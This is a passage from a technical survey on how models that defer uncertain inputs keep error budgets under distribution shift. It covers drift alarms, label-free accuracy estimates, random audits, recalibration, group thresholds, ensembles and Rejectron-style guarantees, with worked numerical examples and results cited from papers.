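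Average confidence over many images can reveal a shift even when confidence in a single image reveals little. These results can therefore be consistent with those for satellite images, where the classifiers that Lehmann and colleagues tested stayed overconfident even when cloud had reduced accuracy to 15%. Suppose cloud lowers confidence by 0.3 standard deviations on average. A random familiar image would then have higher confidence than a random cloudy one only 58% of the time, assuming bell curves of equal width, but the average over 100 cloudy images would be three standard errors below normal. The CUSUM above would tend to miss this change because its allowance of 0.5 is larger, so an operator who expects small changes needs a smaller allowance or a longer window. Even then, the alarm would not show which cloudy images to defer.

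### What to do after an alarm

The *SHIFT-JEV* system responded to an alarm by switching to the stricter of its two certified thresholds. The researchers compared it with a simpler system that kept one threshold throughout, and measured the share of streams in which selective risk after the change exceeded the 10% budget. On MMLU, the share with the smaller model was 98% for the simpler system and 44% for the switching one. With the larger model, it was 100% and 84%. The two systems used slightly different confidence scores, so the switch may not explain the whole difference.

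The stricter threshold helped less with the larger model because that model made many of its mistakes with high confidence. Even with the switch, its selective risk was 12.5% at 59% coverage. The smaller model's selective risk was 10%, but its coverage was only 9%, half of what it was without the switch.

On the user requests with new intents, the smaller model went over budget in 38% of streams after switching, instead of 20%. It answered only about nine of the 200 later requests in each stream, so one mistake was usually enough to exceed the budget. Average selective risk was 8.6%, compared with 7.2% for the simpler system, so the stricter threshold had not made the remaining answers safer.

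### Estimating accuracy without labels

An estimate of the model's accuracy on the new inputs would show whether an alarm matters. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

1. Measure the model's error rate on familiar, labelled data.
2. Find the confidence level that puts the same share of those examples below it.
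3. On the new data, take the share of inputs below that level as the estimated error rate.

Three of the ten answers at the start were wrong, and three had confidence below 0.6, so ATC uses 0.6 as its threshold. If five answers in a new batch of ten fall below 0.6, ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. This estimate is correct if the new batch has as many right answers below 0.6 as wrong answers above it. The original ten had one of each.

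Garg and colleagues compared ATC with averaging the model's confidence. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points, after recalibration on familiar data. The version of ATC shown uses the spread of the model's probabilities as its confidence score.

| New data | Average confidence | ATC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with damaged images | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
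| Satellite images in WILDS | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| New kinds of object within known classes (four datasets) | 21.6–29.9 | 6.6–18.3 |

ATC did well on familiar kinds of object, but much less well when, for example, a class of dogs contained breeds absent from training.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. Suppose a detector reports a tumour whenever a slide shows a certain mark. In the tuning data, half of the slides had tumours, and the mark appeared on 90% of those and 30% of the healthy ones, so the detector was 80% accurate. At a new clinic, the share of slides with the mark falls from 60% to 36%. The operator cannot tell from any number of unlabelled slides which of two explanations is true. If tumours are rarer but the mark still appears on 90%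 of slides with tumours and 30% of healthy ones, one slide in ten has a tumour and the detector is 72% accurate. If marked and unmarked slides are each as likely to contain a tumour as before, the detector is 83% accurate.

In later tests, ATC often erred in the dangerous direction, by overestimating accuracy. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tested it on 11 image datasets. For models that were not trained to make old and new data look alike internally, ATC's estimates were off by 6.7 points on average and were too high in 70% of shifts. In those shifts, the overestimate averaged 8.4 points and tended to grow as true accuracy fell.

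Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a more cautious estimate, an upper limit on the model's error rate on new data. They train a second classifier to agree with the model on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. The limit is the sum of the rise in disagreement, the model's error rate on familiar data, and an allowance for sampling error. It is valid if the second classifier disagrees with the model at least as much as the true labels do. The limit held in 98.9% of the shifts, but was 15 points from the true error rate on average, too loose to check a 10% budget.

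*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ATC error of 4.4 points over 197 image shifts, or 3.5 points with a separate level for each predicted class. The models were trained on data in which some classes were rare, and they tended to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. When the test data contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, estimates from ATC and three related methods were off by 27 points on average, and still by 22 points with separate settings for each class.

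An operator may need only some assurance that accuracy has not fallen too far, rather than an exact figure. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for this. The test uses signals such as the top probability to estimate the chance that each answer is right, then compares the average estimate on new inputs with the average on a labelled test set. The model is judged suitable only if the data contradict the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed margin. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. On satellite images, the test detected every accuracy loss of more than 3 points. However, Pouget and colleagues note that the estimates must also be calibrated on the new data, which cannot be ensured without assumptions about the shift.

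These methods all estimate accuracy over every input, whereas a risk budget applies only to the answers the system keeps. They are also weakest against confident mistakes, which they can't distinguish from confident right answers. In the earlier example of hidden errors, the share of queries above the deferral threshold barely fell while wrong answers more than doubled. An estimate based on the same scores would probably have missed most of that increase.

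### Labels arrive for the wrong inputs

So someone eventually has to check some answers. A deferring system already collects labels, because a clerk or doctor works out the right answer to each deferred input. But nobody checks the answers the system gives without deferring, and selective risk depends only on those. If the model becomes confidently wrong on a new kind of query, the deferred cases may look the same as before.

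In other systems, labels arrive only for accepted cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of a lender, which may see outcomes only for applicants it approved. Either way, the model's own decisions determine which labels exist. In an example from *Hidden Tails* (2026), a measure of loss in the worst cases was 0.64 on the visible labels and 0.78 on all labels.

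The remedy is to audit a random sample of the accepted answers. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) applies this to fraud review, where cases stay with human analysts unless recent random audits support automating them.

Suppose an operator checks 100 randomly chosen accepted answers each week and raises an alarm if at least ten are wrong. The number of errors in 100 independent draws follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chance of an alarm.

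| True selective risk | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 8% | 28% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 13% | 85% |
| 20% | over 99% |

In the example of hidden errors, selective risk rose from 5% to 13%. The audit would give a false alarm in about 3% of normal weeks and catch the rise in the first week 85% of the time. If the rise lasted, the audit would miss it two weeks in a row about 2% of the time. At the earlier price of $1.50 per review, each audit would cost $150, while the hidden errors added $5,700 to the cost of 10,000 queries. The audit would also help locate the problem, since about nine of the 13 errors expected in the sample would come from the new kind of query.

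Auditing only the most doubtful answers would find more errors per check but distort the estimated error rate. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) notes that prioritizing checks in this way biases the feedback even before a shift, and corrects for this using the known chance of checking each input. Suppose a system keeps 1,000 answers, 200 of them just above the threshold. The operator checks half of those 200 and finds 20 errors, then checks 5% of the other 800 and finds two. The raw error rate among the checked answers is 22 out of 140, or 16%. Counting each error in the first group twice and each error in the second group 20 times gives an estimated 80 errors in 1,000 answers, or 8%.

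Shift detectors can help decide when to check more answers. The method in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* reserves some of its limited labels for regular audits and requests a short burst of extra labels after surprising evidence. The regular audits are still necessary because some harmful changes, such as a missing correct option, may not trigger a detector.

A week without an alarm does not prove that the system is within its budget. Nine errors in 100 audited answers would not trigger the alarm, but they are compatible with a true selective risk of up to about 15%, by the same Clopper–Pearson calculation used to certify thresholds. To certify a 10% budget from a sample of that size, the operator would have to find four errors or fewer.

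## How much do recalibration, ensembles and better scores recover?

An operator whose audits find too many errors can move the threshold, rescale the confidence scores or replace them with better ones. Moving the threshold or rescaling can correct scores that are consistently too high, but when wrong answers score above right ones, only scores that rank the inputs differently will help.

### Temperature scaling

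Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's logits by one positive number, the temperature *T*, before softmax turns them into probabilities. If *z*ⱼ is the logit of option *j*, its probability becomes

*p*ⱼ = *e*^(*z*ⱼ/*T*) / Σₖ *e*^(*z*ₖ/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature above 1 lowers the top probability, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The top option stays the same, so accuracy does too. Developers usually choose the temperature that makes the right answers in a labelled set most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling the simplest and fastest of the methods it compared, and often the most effective.

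Recalibration of this kind does little for ranking. Suppose a method replaces every score *s* with *f*(*s*), where *f* is strictly increasing. The answers keep their order, so every threshold on the old scores has a matching threshold on the new ones that accepts exactly the same answers. The risk–coverage curve therefore doesn't change, just as it didn't when the ten scores in the earlier example moved halfway to 1.

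With three or more options, temperature scaling can break this rule slightly, because the top probability depends on all the other logits. The table shows two invented inputs.

| Logits | Top probability, *T* = 1 | Top probability, *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 5, 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| 6, 3, 3 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The second input ranks above the first at a temperature of 1 but below it at a temperature of 2, because it has two competing options that both gain probability as the temperature rises, while the first input has only one strong competing option. With only two options, changing the temperature never changes the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier work in which this reordering slightly improved selective prediction. In their own tests on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of network, temperature scaling improved calibration every time but left the gap to a perfect ranking almost unchanged.

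Some recalibration methods make ranking worse. Histogram binning gives every score within an interval the same new value. With a bin from 0.80 to 0.90, three of the ten answers in the earlier example (0.90, 0.86 and 0.81) would get the same score, although only the first two are right. No threshold could separate them, so the operator with a 10% risk budget could answer two questions instead of four. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning for this reason. They also advise against vector scaling, which rescales each class separately, because an earlier study found that both methods consistently made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

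### Better calibration, same broken budget

Calibration can improve a great deal under shift without making a threshold safe. *SHIFT-JEV* fine-tuned two language models on the four familiar tasks, then chose a temperature using familiar examples. The table shows average ECE over the nine shifted environments.

| Model | Original | After fine-tuning | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.087 |
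| Qwen3-4B | 0.182 | 0.126 | 0.078 |

Fine-tuning produced most of the smaller model's improvement, and temperature scaling removed about a third of the remaining error. Yet this model's certified threshold on the top probability exceeded the 10% budget in 15 of the 27 tests described earlier.

ECE averages over all inputs, whereas selective risk depends only on inputs whose confidence is above the threshold. On Banking77, the set of bank customers' requests, the smaller model's ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.108, but the model was right only 19% of the time. Lowering its typical confidence to match its poor accuracy did not make its most confident answers reliable.

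A single temperature also cannot suit every kind of input. After scaling, both models had an ECE of 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar tasks and 0.08 to 0.17 in new domains. For the smaller model, the whole procedure only reduced ECE from 0.189 to 0.153 on user requests with new intents. A larger correction for those requests would have made the model underconfident on tasks where it was already well calibrated.

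### What new labels buy

The operator can use labels from the new source to set a new threshold directly. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes when Llama-3.1-8B moves from MMLU-Pro to the easier ARC science questions, for which its old threshold was too strict. The table shows coverage with a 10% risk budget for thresholds certified on ARC labels alone, or on ARC and MMLU-Pro labels together.

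| ARC labels | Coverage, ARC labels alone | Coverage, both sets together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 500 labels, coverage was about the same as with a threshold set on ARC from the start. At $1.50 per review, those labels would cost $750. They would have to come from a random sample of inputs, not only from deferred cases.

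Certification takes at least 29 right answers in a row, so it is impossible with 25 labels. With 50 labels, the system must answer at least 29 of the 50 questions, or 58%, to certify any threshold. The average coverage of 27.7% therefore suggests that more than half of the attempts certified nothing, while in the rest the system answered most questions.

The old MMLU-Pro labels helped when there were few new ARC labels, but limited coverage once there were 100 or more. Llama makes many more mistakes on MMLU-Pro than on ARC, and including those mistakes kept the threshold strict. Giving more weight to the old examples that most resembled ARC questions raised coverage to 37.8% without any new labels.

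When a threshold is too loose, recalibrating it on new labels lowers risk but also reduces coverage. When Salem and colleagues recertified Qwen3-4B's threshold after the switch to step-by-step reasoning, selective risk fell from 20.3% to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. For every 100 questions, the stricter threshold deferred another 31, of which the model would have answered about 11 wrongly and 20 correctly.

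Before the prompt change, Qwen answered 86.9% of questions within the same budget. Recalibration brought Qwen back within budget but did not restore that coverage, because a new threshold cannot make the model more accurate or improve its ranking. An operator in this position might do better to restore the old prompt.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Group-specific thresholds protect against changes in the mixture of inputs. Overall selective risk is a weighted average of the risks in each group, so if every group's risk is below 10%, the overall risk is too, whatever the mixture. For this reason, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions removed the violations for Qwen and Llama in the tests described earlier. With extra hard questions, Qwen's average selective risk was 3.4% with separate thresholds and 9.9% with a single one.

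Separate thresholds can also correct a ranking that is good within each group but poor across groups. In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.95 for new queries and 0.80 for familiar ones would defer the overconfident answer to a new query, which scored 0.90, and keep the more reliable answer to a familiar query, which scored 0.85. Separate thresholds don't change the order within each group.

Salem and colleagues' full method adds a general threshold for questions that fail their group's threshold. The table shows the loss of coverage on ARC when there is no distribution shift.

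| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, full method | Violations, single threshold | Violations, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |

Part of this loss of coverage comes from the number of thresholds. To keep the total chance of a bad threshold at 5%, the method allows each of its five thresholds only 1%. At that level, certifying a 10% error budget takes at least 44 answers without a mistake instead of 29, and each group needs its own set of answers. When the researchers removed this correction, Qwen's coverage rose to 58.4%, still without violations. They attribute the remaining loss to the general threshold, which must be certified on the harder-than-average questions that the group thresholds leave behind.

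With Qwen, the method also made many deferrals that weren't needed to meet the risk budget, lowering selective risk to 1.8% when the budget allowed 10%. An operator who expects only small changes in the mixture could lose less coverage by slightly tightening a single threshold.

### Deferring when the confidence itself is doubtful

A system can also defer inputs on which its confidence is unreliable. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) trained a second model, called a selector, to do this.

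If a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer, a prediction of "no cancer" will probably be right, but the patient's care may depend on knowing that the risk is 30%. A system that keeps only its most confident predictions would mostly keep predictions for patients at very low risk. In tests, such a system also deferred a disproportionate number of the patients who later developed cancer.

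The selector is a small network. It receives the first model's confidence and prediction, along with several measures of how unusual the input is. Training works as follows:

1. Alter familiar, labelled data in random ways to imitate a shift.
2. Let the selector choose which altered examples to accept.
3. Find the alterations under which confidence on the accepted examples is least accurate.
4. Adjust the selector to reject examples like those, while still accepting enough inputs overall.

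The selector's training used altered photographs, with changes that included rotation and contrast, and the test photographs had kinds of damage that were absent from training. For lung scans, the researchers changed the share of scans from each of 33 hospitals, then tested the selector on scans from another hospital. Compared with simpler ways of choosing what to defer, the selector typically reduced calibration error among the accepted inputs by 18–25%, averaged over coverage levels.

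This method is meant to make confidence match accuracy on the accepted inputs, but it doesn't limit how often the accepted answers are wrong. An input with a confidence of 0.60 and a 60% chance of a correct answer is well calibrated, so the selector would have no grounds to reject it, even though its 40% chance of error is far above a 10% limit on errors. An operator who wants to limit errors still needs an ordinary confidence threshold as well, and using both defers more inputs than using either alone.

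The result also depends on how well the altered data imitate the real shift. Fisch and colleagues point out that methods for altering images do not necessarily work for other data types, or even for other image tasks. Their results on lung scans were more variable, and they describe changing the mix of hospitals as a relatively weak imitation of a new hospital.

### Is there a better ranking to find?

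Before developing a better confidence score, an operator can test whether one is likely to exist by training a second model to predict the first model's mistakes. If the second model ranks the answers better than the first model's own confidence does, that confidence left out usable information. In question answering, the correctness predictor that Kamath and colleagues trained ranked answers better than the original model's confidence did.

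Rabanser and Papernot connect the test to a strict form of calibration, in which confidence must be accurate within many overlapping groups of inputs as well as on average. A second model can add almost nothing to a model that meets this standard. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this, because overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another.

A comparison of these methods should use labelled inputs from the new source. On familiar data, extra signals may add nothing or do harm. When Salem and colleagues combined several confidence scores for ARC questions, Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 77.2% without reducing violations. A probe trained to predict correctness allowed the system to answer only 5.0% of the questions.

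### Comparing an input with past successes and mistakes

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about choosing between two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. Among all rules that defer the same share of right answers, the lemma says that the one accepting the fewest wrong answers ranks inputs by the ratio

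*p*(input, given a right answer) / *p*(input, given a wrong answer)

This ranks inputs in the same order as the model's true chance of being right, so the ideal ranking has not changed. The lemma suggests a different way to estimate that ranking, by comparing each new input with examples the model got right and examples it got wrong.

One of their scores uses distances in the network's internal representation. Let *u* be the typical distance from a new input to its nearest neighbours among inputs the model got right, and *v* the same distance for inputs it got wrong. The score is log(*v*/*u*). An image with *u* = 2 and *v* = 4 scores log 2, or 0.69. An image with *u* = 20 and *v* = 40 gets the same score, even though it is ten times further from both groups. The score therefore measures how close an input is to the model's successes relative to its mistakes, rather than how unfamiliar the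 input is. Earlier results showed that unfamiliarity is a poor guide to errors.

Heng and Soh also used the gap between the two highest logits, a score from earlier work, and combined it with their own score. The next table gives the AURC of these scores on two tasks. In the first, the CLIP model classified images from ImageNet and six variants of it, which included sketches, damaged photographs and objects in unusual positions. The test sets for the variants also contained ordinary photographs. In the second, a small language model predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews.

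| Score | ImageNet | Average, ImageNet and variants | Reviews, familiar | Reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.122 | 0.139 |
| Distance from all training examples | 0.105 | 0.098 | 0.194 | 0.213 |
| Gap between top two logits | 0.048 | 0.057 | 0.124 | 0.141 |
| Right-versus-wrong distance | 0.046 | 0.059 | 0.124 | 0.142 |
| Gap and right-versus-wrong distance | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.138 |

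On photographs, the combined score reduced average AURC by about 40%, but using the gap between logits gave four fifths of that reduction without any extra data. The reduction was also larger on ordinary ImageNet photographs (56%) than on damaged ones (25%). Much of the improvement therefore comes from replacing a score that worked poorly for this model, not from solving a problem specific to shift.

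At very low temperatures, only the runner-up class noticeably affects the top probability, so the top probability ranks inputs almost exactly as the gap between the top two logits does. An operator could therefore try to match the gap's success by ranking inputs at a much lower temperature than the one that gives the best calibration.

On reviews, the best new score, a different combination, reduced AURC only from 0.139 to 0.136 under shift, about the same improvement as on familiar reviews. The gap between logits did slightly worse than the top probability.

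The lemma's guarantee holds only if the estimated ratio is correct for the inputs the model receives. Heng and Soh estimate it from training examples, so a new kind of mistake that resembles past successes still gets a high score. But the method needs few labels. With 1% of ImageNet's labelled photographs, the combined score still beat the gap alone, and with 0.1%, or about one photograph per class, the two performed equally well.

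### Training a model to be less sure

Another approach is to change the model. In *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) train a classifier normally, then run it on a held-out set of familiar, labelled examples. They continue training it to give the correct answer on the original training data and the held-out examples it got right, and to spread its probability evenly over all the options on the held-out examples it got wrong. The second goal has half the weight of the first.

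The method needs no data from the new source, but it relies on new mistakes resembling familiar ones. The table compares it with ordinary fine-tuning and with an average of five separately trained networks. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same held-out examples but trains the model to answer all of them correctly. Each cell gives accuracy on all images, then accuracy after deferring the least confident 10%.

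| Method | Damaged CIFAR-10 images | Tumour slides, new hospitals | Satellite images, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 56.4%, 59.6% | 63.1%, 70.4% | 50.9%, 55.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.6%, 61.9% | 72.8%, 75.4% | 51.8%, 56.0% |
| Training for low confidence on errors | 59.4%, 64.1% | 78.7%, 82.5% | 51.9%, 56.2% |
| Average of five networks | 57.2%, 61.8% | 71.8%, 74.0% | 55.0%, 58.6% |

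One of the figures for tumour slides must be wrong. The original network's reported accuracy rises from 63.1% to 70.4% when 10% of the slides are deferred, but even a perfect ranking could raise it to only 70.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning is a better comparison than the original network anyway, because it uses the same labels.

Against that comparison, the new method was 7.1 points ahead on tumour slides after deferral and 5.9 points ahead before it. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, it was 2.2 points ahead after deferral and 1.8 before. Most of the improvement therefore came from better answers, and only a little from better choices about which ones to defer. On satellite images, the difference of 0.2 points was well within the variation between training runs.

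The extra caution slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. With 10% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images deferred, accuracy was 98.0% for the new method and 99.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

Choi and colleagues use unlabelled images from the new source to detect images that belong to none of the known classes. They lower confidence on all the unlabelled images, including those from familiar classes, while the labelled training data keep confidence high on those classes. This raised the average AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from four quite different datasets from 0.907 to 0.996.

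The method worked less well when the new classes resembled the old ones. The researchers trained a network on half the classes in a dataset and tested whether it could recognise images from the other half as new. On CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.812. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.754 to 0.743, and accuracy on the familiar classes fell from 78.3% to 71.8%.

### When several networks disagree

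An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Networks trained separately on the same data start from different random values and tend to find different solutions. These solutions agree where the data determine the answer, but they can disagree elsewhere.

Suppose two networks give a slide a 0.90 chance of containing a tumour and a third gives it 0.10. Each network alone would have answered, because the third is 0.90 confident that there is no tumour. But the average is 0.63, so an ensemble with a confidence threshold of 0.85 defers. Averaging can therefore change how slides rank by confidence, since a slide that all three networks score at 0.90 keeps that score. But if all the networks in an ensemble rely on the same misleading feature, such as a chest tube in X-rays, they agree on the wrong answer and the average remains high.

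*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of methods under shift. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but fell behind as the shift grew, while ensembles held up best overall. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 tests, which involved no shift, averaging five networks reduced the gap to a perfect ranking more than any other method they tried.

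*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) argues that a single, larger network with similar accuracy can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates and performance under shift. This challenges the idea that disagreement between networks explains the ensemble's benefits. An ensemble may then be mainly a convenient way to get a more accurate model.

The results in the table above partly support this. On satellite images, deferring 10% added 4.3 points of accuracy for the single network and only 3.6 for the ensemble, so the ensemble's whole advantage came from more accurate answers. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, deferral added 3.2 of a possible 6.3 points for the single network and 4.6 of a possible 6.4 for the ensemble, so the ensemble did rank its answers better there. For eye scans, averaging three networks caught more errors than one network on Indian scans but fewer on severe cases.

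An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much compute to train and run as a single network. Rabanser proposes a method that needs only one training run. It saves copies of the network at different points during training and measures how much their predictions vary. Because the copies come from the same run, they may cover fewer alternatives than separately trained networks do.

Training several large language models is usually impractical, so developers measure disagreement in other ways. *SHIFT-JEV* repeats each multiple-choice question with the options in a different order and measures how much the probabilities change. This doubles the computation for each decision, and the researchers tried it only with Qwen3-0.6B. Adding this signal improved AURC under shift from 0.231 to 0.227. It reduced violations from five to four at a 10% risk budget, but increased them from 14 to 16 over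 all three budgets.

Reordering the options or sampling repeatedly from one model can reveal an unstable guess, but not a mistake the model makes every time. Using different models might help more, but only if they make different mistakes. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, three language models repeated 96% of the most confident rating errors made by Jev, a decision model, so agreement among the models would have made those errors look safer.

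Agreement was more informative on JudgeBench, where Jev and GPT-6 Astra shared only 15 mistakes. A system that kept only the verdicts on which the two models agreed would answer 281 of the 350 pairs, or 80%, with an error rate of 5.3%. GPT-6 Astra alone had an error rate of 6.9% on all 350. Deferring a fifth of the pairs would lower the error rate by only 1.6 points, because the shared mistakes remain. If the two models' errors had been independent, the error rate would have been about 2%.

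### The remedies side by side

The gains below come from different tests and measures, so they cannot be used to rank the remedies. For group thresholds, the losses in coverage are for the full method, while the gains are for separate thresholds alone.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Data needed | Cost | Measured gain under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Threshold | Familiar labels | Almost none | ECE from 0.126 to 0.087 (Qwen3-0.6B, after fine-tuning) |
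| New threshold | Threshold | 100 to 500 new labels | Labelling, and lower coverage if the old threshold was too loose | Coverage from 28.8% to 70.4%, or selective risk from 20.3% to 6.7% |
| Group thresholds | Threshold, and ranking between groups | Labels for every group, and a way to recognise the groups | 21 to 37 points of coverage | Violations from 47% to 0% (Qwen), 32% to 0% (Llama), 15% to 11% (Gemma) |
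| Deferring doubtful confidence | Threshold | Familiar labels and realistic simulated shifts | A second model and some coverage | Calibration error 18–25% lower |
| Right-versus-wrong distance with logit gap | Ranking | Familiar labels | A search through stored examples | AURC from 0.084 to 0.050 on photographs, 0.139 to 0.138 on reviews |
| Training for low confidence on errors | Ranking, but mostly accuracy | Held-out familiar labels | Further training | 0.2 to 7.1 points of accuracy at 90% coverage, compared with ordinary fine-tuning |
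| Average of five networks | Ranking and accuracy | None beyond the training data | Five times the computation | 2.2 points of accuracy at 90% coverage on damaged images, 3.4 on satellite images |

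## What can be guaranteed when the new data are unknown?

The remedies described so far work best when the new inputs resemble something the developer already has, such as familiar mistakes, simulated shifts or a few hundred newly labeled examples. A guarantee must hold even when the new inputs resemble none of these, which is impossible without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old.

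### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a model uses a single blood measurement to predict whether a patient is ill, and every patient in its training and calibration data has a value below 50. A new patient has a value of 55. The data are consistent with everyone above 50 being healthy, and equally with everyone above 50 being ill. The model, its confidence score and its threshold are the same in both cases, so any answer for the new patient is wrong in one of them.

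Answering at random doesn't help, because the chance of error is still at least 50% in one of the worlds. If a wrong answer costs $10, as before, the worst-case expected cost of answering is at least $5, while deferring costs $1.50. More patients below 50 or a better confidence score would not change this.

The same problem can arise below 50. If the link between measurement and illness could take any form, two worlds could also differ at 43.7, between training patients at 43.6 and 43.8. The system would then have to defer every value it had not already seen. Certification on exchangeable data avoids this only because new patients then fall in each region about as often as the calibration patients did. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* that one recent method could exceed its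 risk target even on such data, and their replacement for it still assumes exchangeability.

### Finding the gaps with unlabelled inputs

Now suppose that illness occurs only in one continuous band of values, and that every training patient is healthy. The band must then lie in a gap between the training patients' values, but it could be any gap. A system that deferred whenever the training data did not determine the answer would defer every new value. Kalai and Kanade point out that this can happen even when the new data come from the same source as the old.

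Unlabelled new inputs show which gaps could produce the most errors. Suppose 100 new patients arrive, with 40 in one gap and the other 60 each in a separate gap. Only one gap can contain the band, so there can be at most 40 errors.

| Policy | Cost of deferrals | Most errors possible | Worst-case total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "healthy" for everyone | $0 | 40 | $400 |
| Defer the 40 in the crowded gap | $60 | 1 | $70 |
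| Defer everyone | $150 | 0 | $150 |

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) extended this idea in *Beyond Perturbations* to any family of classifiers with a limited VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For single bands, *d* is 2, because a band can pick out any subset of two values but cannot include the outer two of three values without the middle one. They assume that one fixed rule from the family correctly labels every input, old or new.

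Let *P* be the source of the old inputs and *Q* the source of the new ones. The system receives *n* labelled inputs from *P* and *n* unlabelled inputs from *Q*. In what Goldwasser and colleagues call PQ learning, it must keep the following sum below a small number ε with high probability:

share of *P* inputs deferred + share of *Q* inputs answered wrongly

The definition limits deferrals on *P* because no useful limit is possible on *Q*. For example, if every new patient has a value above 50, the system should defer them all. The deferral rate on *Q* is at most the rate on *P* plus the total variation distance, which is the smallest share of inputs that must change to turn one distribution into the other. The error term is a share of all new inputs, so selective risk, the error rate among inputs the system does not defer, can be much higher.

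Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled data.
2. Among the classifiers in the family that agree with it on every training input, find the one that disagrees with it on the most new inputs not yet deferred.
3. Defer every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such classifier disagrees on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

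Each round defers more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, so the algorithm would not have stopped if the first classifier were still wrong on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs.

To carry out step 2, the algorithm builds an artificial dataset with many copies of each training input and one copy of each new input. Each new input is labelled with the opposite of the first classifier's answer. The algorithm then needs to find the classifier in the family that makes the fewest errors on this dataset, which ordinary neural network training isn't guaranteed to do.

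With probability 1 − δ, the deferral rate on *P* is at most ε\* and the error rate on *Q* is at most 2ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8*d* ln(2*n*)/*n*) + 8 ln(16/δ)/*n*

The table shows these limits for 95% confidence.

| VC dimension | Examples of each kind | Deferred from *P*, at most | Wrong on *Q*, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 13% | 26% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 34% | 68% |

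Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method in this setting can improve on √(*d*/*n*) by more than constant and logarithmic factors. When labels are noisy and even the best classifier in the family may be wrong on 8% of inputs, there is also no method that can guarantee to keep both rates below 10%.

In one experiment on handwritten letters, half the test set consisted of nearly identical copies of images that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on this test. The 76.8% probably describes only the copies, because the network accepted most of the ordinary letters and got nearly all of those right. SelectiveNet evaluates each image separately, so it cannot detect that the same images are repeated.

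A simpler version of their method trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and deferred those that looked new. It had low error and deferred few ordinary letters. A similar detector worked poorly in the question-answering tests by Kamath and colleagues.

### A price for every deferral

Kalai and Kanade count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a deferral as a loss of *c*, which is 0.15 at the earlier prices. Their method chooses a probability of deferring for each new input so that, together, these probabilities minimise the highest average loss possible under any rule that fits the training data. The calculation uses only the training data, the new inputs, the family of rules and *c*, all of which the operator has.

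In the example of 100 patients, the lowest worst-case cost is $68.50, slightly less than in the table. The system can answer for one of the 40 patients in the crowded gap at no extra risk, because the band can cause an error there or in another gap, but not in both.

With *n* labelled and *n* unlabelled inputs, the expected loss per input is at most

*c* × (total variation distance between *P* and *Q*) + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*

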